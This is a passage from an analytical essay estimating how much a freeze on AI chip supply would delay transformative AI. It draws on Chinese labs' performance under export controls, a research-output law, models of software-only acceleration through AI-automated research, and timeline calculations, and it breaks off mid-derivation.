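Chinese developers offer a partial natural experiment, because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Individual training runs can differ by about as much. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4×10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4×10^25 for OpenAI's o1.

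The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than one might expect. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

A simple calculation shows what these lags mean. If training compute at the frontier grows 5× a year and software improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. A developer with equally good software and a tenth of the compute would then be

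log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years

behind, or about ten months. With software improving 6× a year, the lag would be eight months. The observed lag is therefore about what the shortage of chips would cause by itself, and there is no sign that having fewer chips for experiments has left Chinese developers with worse methods.

Their models also improved without larger training runs. R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2025. In November, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145.1 with almost the same training compute. That is about seven points a year, half the 14 points a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for the best models. On the original scale of the index, seven points is about 0.3 units, the same as the fixed-budget estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The match may be a coincidence, since each score is uncertain by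 about two points and the models come from different companies.

These developers also learn from the leaders, which seriously confounds the measurement. They read American papers, hire researchers who have worked at American companies and distil American models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation alone can make training several times more efficient. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credited the companies' own efficiency.

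There is good evidence for that efficiency. DeepSeek invented a form of attention (the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another) that needs less compute, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy other labs. But most of the biggest advances, including large Transformer language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips.

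tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate home-grown capability from capability that depends on the United States, such as distillation and smuggled chips. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A worldwide halt raises the same question for everyone, because no developer would have a better-equipped leader to learn from.

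American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, which may provide a weak test of how much copying has mattered. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag of Chinese models may reach nine months. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the gap is widening, copying may have mattered a great deal. But Artificial Analysis had just replaced many of its tests with harder ones, and the Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

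The choice of test matters in other cases too. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest models at hacking. Benchmarks may therefore understate how far a developer with few chips lags behind.

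Chinese developers' supply of chips also grew throughout this period, so their record shows the effect of having less compute, which is a milder constraint than compute that has stopped growing. To estimate the effect of a complete stop, we need a model of how research effort produces better methods.

### A law of research output

Economists use a standard law to relate research effort to results, and Ho and Whitfill apply it to AI software:

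dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the compute requirement halves. dA/dt is how fast A rises per year.
- E is research effort, which combines the work of researchers with experiment compute. (It has nothing to do with the E in the scaling law for prediction error.)
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. If it is lower, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing.
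- β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, each further percentage point takes more effort than the last.
- k is a constant that converts effort into results.

Now suppose that a halt fixes the number of chips available for experiments and that the number of researchers also stays constant, so E no longer changes. Let A0 be the efficiency on the day of the halt and g0 its growth rate on that day. The solution takes four steps:

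1. Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate. On the day of the halt it is g0 = k × A0^(−β) × E^λ, so k × E^λ = g0 × A0^β.
2. Putting this back into the law gives dA/dt = g0 × A0^β × A^(1−β).
3. Moving everything that contains A to one side and integrating from the day of the halt gives (A^β − A0^β) / β = g0 × A0^β × t.
4. Solving for A gives

A(t) = A0 × (1 + β × g0 × t)^(1/β)

The growth rate after t years is g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t), which falls towards zero. Efficiency still has no upper limit in this model, because the expression in brackets keeps growing. If β is 0, the solution becomes ordinary exponential growth, A0 × e^(g0 × t), as with a constant 3× a year.

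Past growth rates give some information about β. If software improved at a steady rate g while effort grew at a steady rate h, the law implies β × g = λ × h. Ho and Whitfill estimate h from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3× a year. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, effort grew about 3.2× a year, so h ≈ 1.15.

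If g0 is the same as the past rate g, then β × g0 equals λ × h, and the growth rate halves after 1/(λ × h) years. This is about ten months if λ is 1 and 21 months if λ is 0.5. The halving time is the same whether software was improving 3× or 10× a year. Faster past progress still leads to a larger total gain, because growth starts from a higher rate and β is smaller.

The table shows how many times lower the compute requirement would be after a halt. For each starting rate, the positive values of β correspond to a λ of about 0.5 and about 1.

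| Rate at the halt | β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 0 (no slowdown) | 3× | 9× | 240× | 59,000× |
| 3× a year | 0.5 | 2.4× | 4.4× | 14× | 42× |
| 3× a year | 1 | 2.1× | 3.2× | 6.5× | 12× |
| 10× a year | 0.25 | 6.2× | 21× | 230× | 2,100× |
| 10× a year | 0.5 | 4.6× | 11× | 46× | 160× |

The slowdown matters less than the starting rate in the first year or two, but it makes a very large difference over ten years. With a starting rate of 3× a year and a β of 0.5, the requirement falls 42-fold in a decade, compared with 59,000-fold if the rate stayed constant. Even with no upper limit on the total reduction, progress can be too slow to matter much in practice. At the same starting rate with a β of 1, a hundredfold reduction takes 90 years.

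The law is a rough guide. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill also warn that it relies on poor data, since OpenAI's researchers benefit from uncounted work done elsewhere. The law includes no minimum amount of compute below which every method fails, although one may exist, and no term for the size of training runs. If part of past progress came from scaling up the Transformer, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the starting rate should be lower than the measured rate.

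Effort might not stay constant after a halt. A company could raise E by moving chips from its products to experiments, while chip failures would lower it. Companies could also hire more researchers, or AI systems could do more of the research. Either would break the assumption of constant labour.

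## Judging whether AI research by AI could replace new chips

With constant research labour, software progress slows after a halt. AI systems that do research could change this, because a company could add researchers without hiring anyone. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of a model, or a more capable one, which can then look for further software improvements. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress speeds up with no new chips. Forethought calls this a "software intelligence explosion", and a plainer name is software-only acceleration.

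*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three such loops, which work through better software, better chip designs and larger chip production. A halt would leave only the software loop. Most writers on software-only acceleration assume a fixed number of chips to keep the argument simple, and in a halt that assumption would be close to true.

### The condition for acceleration

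Each software improvement adds research capacity but makes the next improvement harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to show how these effects compete. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. In one version of the model, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the other it takes one and a half times as many.

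| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers (3× each time) | Months | Papers (1.5× each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first version, progress slows down. In the second, the doubling times shrink so fast that their total never exceeds eight months, at which point the toy model gives infinite efficiency. Real software would reach some limit before that. The dividing line between the two is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers.

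Eth and Davidson express the condition in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the research law's notation, r is λ/β.

Suppose AI takes over all AI research and the first doubling after that takes one month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 8 days, and software improves a hundredfold in about eleven weeks. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves a hundredfold in about 18 months. So even a weakening feedback loop could close a large gap between the compute needed for transformative AI and the ceiling set by the halt in chip supply.

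Much of that speed comes from assuming that the first doubling takes one month. At 3× a year, software efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, so a one-month doubling means that automation has already made research nearly eight times faster. If the first doubling took 7.6 months and r were 0.7, a hundredfold improvement would take about 11 years.

Eth and Davidson suggest that better methods would shorten training runs and so speed up the loop. But if a developer's target needs all the compute its chips can provide in 100 days, the final training run would still take 100 days, even if the research behind it took a week.

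Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates of r from Epoch AI's work on past software progress. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson think that post-training might double the estimate for AI, and that capability gains not measured by efficiency data might double it again. Their best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

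The image recognition figure is the most relevant of these, but it describes how efficiently developers train models, while the number of AIs doing research depends on how efficiently models run. Training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates in image recognition. A larger problem is that Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, and those people also had more computing power every year. If the extra computing power contributed to the progress, the estimate of r is too high for a world in which only the number of researchers grows.

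### Whether more researchers help without more chips

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill correct for this. By their figures for OpenAI, research effort, weighted two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1 (3× a year), so it doubled 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96 times for each doubling of research effort. With chips fixed, only labour grows, and each doubling of labour yields a third of that, or about 0.32 doublings of software efficiency.

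That is far below 1, so the loop dies out. Software progress stays steady only if effort keeps growing by 1.15 natural-log units a year. For labour alone to achieve that, it would have to grow three times as fast, or about 32-fold a year. The number of AI researchers grows as software reduces the compute each one needs, so software would also have to improve about 32-fold a year. Of the estimates in the previous section, only MIRI's higher figure of 60× is above that.

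This calculation assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether it can. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. When it is exactly 1, fixed weights like Ho and Whitfill's apply. When it is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and at 0 they only work in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

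If research labour and compute are complements, a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of research however many AI researchers there are. With equal weight on the two inputs, the maximum is

2^(σ / (1 − σ)) times today's speed

The limit is 2× when σ is 0.5, about 5× when it is 0.7 and 32× when it is 0.83. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI, which pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that a value that low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, though it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

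Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to provide one. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as researchers became more expensive relative to compute.

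The estimated σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, and estimated a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

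The versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier experiment became more expensive as the largest models grew quickly. Throughout, companies spent a rising share of their research money on compute. If compute is the input, they bought more of it as it became cheaper, as one expects if it can substitute for labor. But if the input is frontier experiments, companies spent more on them even as they became more expensive, because they could not do without them.

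Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant for the whole decade, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it fell below 1, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

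Forethought gives several reasons to think that chips would limit AI research less than machines limit a factory:

- Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. Automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude.
- The estimates cover larger numbers of workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster.
- As methods improve, each experiment at a given level of capability takes less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
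- Some ways to improve AI, such as better tools and instructions for a finished model, need few large experiments.

The point that experiments could need less compute matters most, because the number of experiments could then keep growing during a halt meant to freeze it. Eth and Davidson add that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs doing the research could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

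A sceptic could object that experiments on small models teach little about the best ones. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier experiments has fallen for ten years without slowing software progress. This record is weaker evidence that software progress would continue through a long halt if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the progress came from methods that bring gains at larger scale, because training runs grew throughout those ten years but would eventually stop growing in such a halt.

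Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, in which case limited chip supply would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration. It tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI says earlier analyses underestimated the rate of software progress, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than they suggested, but also left out methods that depend on scale, which makes it less likely. It considers the overall effect unclear.

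A halt in chip supply could fail to keep AI below the compute needed for transformative AI long before growth met Forethought's definition of an explosion. Under the medium-horizon biological anchor, the compute needed would have to fall 100-fold to match the most that all the world's chips could provide, and 4,100-fold to match the most that one site could provide.

### What AI has added to AI research so far

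AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, but it is much less clear that this is making their models improve faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

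Both statements can be true. If ideas become harder to find, a steady rate of progress takes more research effort every year, and AI may be supplying part of the increase. If it is, AI would be helping to keep progress steady while the chip supply grows, without speeding it up. After a halt, progress would then slow less than the research law predicts for human researchers alone.

Anthropic may be further along. METR estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is the best evidence of a real acceleration, though the estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's chip supply grew over the same period, so even a reliable estimate would not show what AIs doing research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

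Automating most of the work can bring only a modest speed-up if people still have to do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for this case. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited compute the research capacity of a human team cannot rise by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortfall on another. Automating 90% of the tasks then raises capacity at most tenfold, because people can put ten times as much effort into the remaining 10%. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. Automating 99% raises these limits to a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. Once AI can do every task, this particular limit disappears.

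Other limits would remain. Besides human labour, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: compute for running AI researchers, compute for experiments, compute for training, and data. After a halt, the first three would have to draw on the same chips. A company that used half its research chips to run AI researchers would have the other half for their experiments and for training.

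Forecasts of full automation vary widely. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that Gemini 4 Argon reached neither of Google's critical thresholds, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. The site gives about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of its lower alert thresholds before the end of 2027. 鲍, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进*, reported in August that Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI both said at a conference that they expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said at the same conference that current technology was far from that stage. He also called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending, which gives companies a reason to be optimistic about it in public.

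Better measurements would make this easier to judge. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed the automation of AI research, which some observers saw as a step towards full automation and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. They propose tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. The most useful test for judging the effect of a halt would be to keep a team's chips constant for several months and compare its progress with and without AI systems doing research.

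### How far software could go

Even a strong feedback loop would stop if software reached its limits before the compute requirement had fallen to the ceiling. Human learning gives a reason to think that the limits are much further away. The argument has four premises:

1. As in the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s learns everything a scientist knows with about 10^24 FLOP.
2. Some people who learn this way can do original science, the ability that many estimates of the requirement for transformative AI use as their target.
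3. A brain is a physical system, so the laws of physics allow learning this efficient, and a computer could in principle match it.
4. Existing chips can do far more than 10^24 FLOP. In 100 days, one large site could do 10,000 times as much, and all the world's chips 400,000 times as much.

If the premises are true, some method would let the existing chips train an AI capable of science, so the physical limit a halt puts on compute could not by itself keep such AI out of reach forever. Grok 4's training run already used about 500 times as much compute as a human lifetime. Under the medium-horizon anchor, training with 2026 methods would require about 40 million times as much compute as a human lifetime. That leaves far more room for improvement than the factor of 100 or 4,100 needed to bring the requirement down to the ceilings.

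The brain's speed is uncertain. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith got by counting synaptic signals, a lifetime of learning would take 10^26 FLOP, only a hundredth of what one site could do. But at 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary, it would take 10^30 FLOP, more than all the world's chips could do in 100 days.

A synapse both stores and processes information, whereas a chip has to move data between its memory and its processors, so a learning method copied from the brain might leave a chip idle most of the time. Even at 0.4% utilisation instead of 40%, one site could still do a hundred times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. It would be a more serious problem if existing chips could hardly run the method at all, which premise 3 does not rule out.

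A more common objection is that a child does not start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain before birth, using 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate, so counting only the 10^24 FLOP of a lifetime would be like counting only the last stage of training an AI model. But whatever evolution passed on had to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. That is too little to store most of what an adult knows, so evolution's main contribution was probably a very good design for learning. Anyone who has such a design can reuse it without repeating the search that found it.

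Developers would still have to find it. They have advantages that evolution lacked, such as a huge stock of human writing and the ability to choose experiments. But they have no method to copy, because nobody knows how the brain learns so much from so little.

Estimates of how far AI software efficiency can ultimately improve are mostly guesses. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden asked people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain. In the comments on the paper, one of the two called these limits "especially speculative" and agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range, with more probability on very large accelerations.

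Progress could also be slow even if software is far from its limits. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches those limits, and nobody knows how early the fall will begin. If r drops below 1 soon after AI takes over the research, further gains could take decades, even though human learning suggests that the compute requirement could fall by a factor of many millions.

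## Calculating whether and when the ceiling is crossed

Under the medium-horizon biological anchor, transformative AI would require 4.1×10^31 FLOP with the methods of late 2026. That is 100 times what all the world's chips could do in 100 days and 4,100 times what one large site could do in the same time. If software progress keeps cutting the requirement by a factor of three each year, the world's chips can meet it after log(100) / log(3) = 4.2 years, and the site after 7.6. For a halt at the end of 2026, that would be early 2031 and mid-2034.

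Those dates assume that research keeps its pace without new chips. Under the research law introduced earlier, progress slows after a halt. Setting the gain in software efficiency equal to the gap G and solving for time gives

t = (G^β − 1) / (β × g0)

where g0 is the growth rate on the day of the halt (ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for 3× a year) and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a gap of 100 and a β of 0.5, t is (10 − 1) / (0.5 × 1.1), or about 16 years.

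### Where β comes from

β can't be observed directly, but the research law implies that β = λ × h / g. Here λ is the return to extra research effort, h is the past growth rate of research effort, and g is the past growth rate of software efficiency. Training compute grew 3.6× a year and software efficiency grew 3× a year, so if training compute is a fair proxy for research effort, h / g = ln 3.6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.17.

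The developers of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, based λ on interviews and surveys of AI researchers. They estimated that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.47. If research effort rose in proportion to compute, λ would be 1 and β 1.17. OpenAI's growth in staff and compute gave similar values earlier, about 0.5 and 1. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a range of 0.3 to 1, based on educated guesses.

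The effect of the choice goes from slight to very large as the gap grows. The next table shows how many years after the halt a 100-day run on all the world's chips could meet each of the earlier estimates.

| Estimate of the requirement | Gap | No slowdown (β = 0) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year time horizon | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Crox's correction of Davidson's model | 6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
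| Direct Approach, after Epoch AI's adjustment | 9 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Medium-horizon biological anchor | 100 | 4.2 | 16 | 90 |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 3,400 | 7.4 | 105 | 3,100 |

With a β of 0.5, the first tenfold improvement takes 3.9 years and the next takes more than 12. The value of β therefore matters little under the Direct Approach. It matters much more under the medium-horizon anchor, where even raising β from 1 to 1.17 lengthens the estimate from 90 years to about 170.

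### Training for years instead of months

A 100-day training run makes little sense if software barely improves. The best length is about 1/g, where g is the growth rate of software progress. That is 11 months when software improves 3× a year, and nearly three years if g falls to a third of that value.

If β is 0.5 and somebody controls all the world's chips, the fastest way to meet the medium-horizon requirement is to do research for 3.8 years, start training in late 2030 with the methods available then, and train for 2.8 years. The model would be ready 6.7 years after the halt instead of 16.

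| Who trains, and for how long | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, 100 days | 4.2 years | 9.1 years | 16 years | 90 years |
| All chips, best run length | 4.0 years | 5.6 years | 6.7 years | 9.1 years |
| One large site, 100 days | 7.6 years | 34 years | 115 years | 3,700 years |
| One large site, best run length | 7.4 years | 17 years | 27 years | 63 years |

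The figures for the best run length include the training itself, while those for 100 days give the date when training could start.

Much of the protection that slow software progress seems to offer thus comes from assuming short training runs. But I doubt that anyone would commit every AI chip on Earth to one run for 2.8 years, since none would be left for products or other research. A single site is easier to commit, but with a β of 0.5 its best run lasts ten years, much longer than developers have kept any chip in frontier training.

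Chip failures can prevent a developer from ever reaching the compute requirement, rather than only delaying it. If 10% of the world's chips fail each year and β is 0.5, software at first improves faster than the stock of chips shrinks, but after about 17 years the stock shrinks faster than software improves. By then the gap has narrowed only 18-fold, so a 100-day run never reaches a requirement that starts 100 times above the ceiling. A long run still reaches it, in about nine years, compared with 6.7 without failures. Both results are somewhat optimistic for the developer because they don't account for failures reducing the chips available for experiments.

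A single site could avoid most of this by taking spare chips from elsewhere. At the same failure rate, the world's stock could keep a site the size of Colossus 2 full for more than 30 years.

### Time horizons when compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do without a figure for the requirement. They ask how slower growth in compute would affect METR's 50% time horizon. Their derivation has three steps:

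1. The horizon depends on effective compute. Its growth rate is therefore ε times the combined growth rates of training compute and software efficiency, where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
2. Software follows the research law, with experiment compute as the only form of effort. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate h, software growth settles at (λ/β) × h.
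3. If training compute also grows at the rate h, the horizon grows at ε × (1 + λ/β) × h.

Both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Because this calculation leaves out labour, it excludes software-only acceleration by assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues add a term for a growing number of human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

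They tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used nearly the same methods across sizes. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and it levels off at the top of the compute range.

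Their estimate of ε is 0.454, compared with the 0.62 derived earlier from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. With the lower slope, going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-year horizon would take 5,500 times as much compute instead of 550 times, which puts the requirement at 5.5×10^30 FLOP. The world's chips would then fall short by a factor of 14 instead of 1.4. At 3× a year with a β of 0.5, closing that gap would take five years instead of four months.

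To estimate delays, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress towards that horizon would come after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling off suggests they might, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

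Recent models have already reached that one-week milestone, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated. If the horizon grew in proportion to compute, compute growth would also have had to speed up almost twofold. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, but in the paper's data its compute had already been growing more than threefold a year. Something else must have contributed, such as heavier spending on reinforcement learning or AI's help with research. The constant of proportionality evidently changes, although compute may still be the main cause of the horizon's growth.

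### Why progress fades instead of stopping

Put zero compute growth into the proportional rule and the time horizon stops growing altogether. That describes where growth ends up after a long time, and the path there is slow. Under the research law, the growth rate of software, g, changes according to

dg/dt = g × (λ × h − β × g)

While effort is growing quickly, g settles within months at the value that makes the bracket zero. When h is zero, only the second term remains, which gives the gradual slowdown described earlier.

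Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency has been growing 3.5× a year. With that starting rate, a β of 1 and their value of ε, the time horizon at fixed training compute would grow 1.4-fold in the first year after a halt and 3.3-fold over ten years. A 40-hour horizon would rise to about 130 hours in a decade, a gain that takes six months at the recent rate of growth. Developers could still increase training compute from about 10^27 FLOP to the 10^28 FLOP that a large site could supply, which would multiply the horizon by another 2.8. The horizon would then be a little over two working months, far short of a year.

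Anyone who accepts this model should therefore expect a halt to hold AI back for a very long time. The main reason to reject the model is that it leaves out AI researchers.

### How the date of the halt changes the delay

The AI Futures Model does include AI researchers. In an early 2026 version using the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, AI reached the Automated Coder milestone (AI that can replace a company's software engineers) in 2030. Stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed this to 2039, so the remaining progress took twelve years instead of three.

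A simplified calculation shows where the fourfold slowdown comes from:

- Experiment compute was growing roughly threefold a year and human labour twofold, and the model has both slowing by 2030.
- Ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times the coding labour raises it only two- or threefold. Experiment compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in effort.
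- After the freeze, software growth gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been. Averaged over the twelve years, it is about half.
- Training compute stops growing too, which removes roughly half of the remaining progress and leaves a quarter of the original speed.

Stopping growth at the start of 2029 instead delayed the milestone by only about a year, to March 2031, as the remaining progress took 2.2 years rather than 1.2. The freeze had a larger effect on the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, which rose from 1.3 years to four. With the 2027 freeze, it rose to well over five.

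An earlier halt causes a longer delay because it leaves a larger gap that only software progress can close, and that progress slows after the halt. The same is true in the medium-horizon example, where the world ceiling would grow about 2.5× a year without a halt and meet the requirement in 2.3 years. With 100-day runs and a β of 0.5, a halt at the end of 2026 delays the crossing by 14 years. A year later, the gap has shrunk to a factor of 13 and a halt delays the crossing by 3.5 years. After another year, the gap is a factor of 1.8 and the delay is only four months. Long training runs would reduce the 14-year delay to roughly four years, but an early halt would still delay the crossing the most.

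These delays also depend on how fast compute would have grown otherwise. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would soon slow because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. It estimated that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. If the world ceiling grew only 1.5× a year without a halt, it would reach the medium-horizon requirement in 3.1 years instead of 2.3, so a halt would add less delay. Growth showed little sign of slowing in 2025, when the world's chip stock tripled.

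The 2030 starting point of the freeze runs is now out of date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, an AI researcher that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. If they are right, a halt at the end of 2026 would be more like the 2029 freeze than the 2027 one, and would delay automated coding by perhaps a year.

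Another estimate from the same research group supports this conclusion. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit the share of their compute used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so the cap would cut that share by more than a factor of four. Unlike a halt in chip supply, the cap would let companies keep adding chips, so the amount of compute used for capabilities research could still grow.

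### Cutting the chip stock as well

A government might also shut down some existing chips. A 2026 analysis using a modified AI Futures Model compared a freeze with a tenfold cut followed by a freeze. The time between capability milestones was about six times as long with the cut as with the freeze alone (80% interval 3.5 to 8). The median was closer to five when the cut came two years before the Automated Coder.

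The analysis had to change how the model treated software. Most models of AI progress multiply all the training compute a company has ever spent by its current software efficiency. If the company finds a method twice as efficient, its existing model becomes twice as good at once, as though the company had retrained it for free. In reality, a new method helps only the compute spent after it exists. The modified model therefore adds up effective compute as the company spends it:

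dK/dt = P × A

K is the effective compute in the company's best model, P is the training compute it spends per year, and A is the efficiency of its software. The difference between K and P matters most when P suddenly falls. If P fell tenfold, dividing past compute by ten as well would exaggerate the damage, since the company keeps its trained model. Counting past compute in full and assuming that every new method improves it would understate the damage.

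With the corrected equation, K grows at the rate P × A / K. A tenfold cut in P immediately reduces that rate to a tenth. It then recovers somewhat, as better software makes each FLOP worth more, until K and A grow at the same rate. Call the lasting slowdown N:

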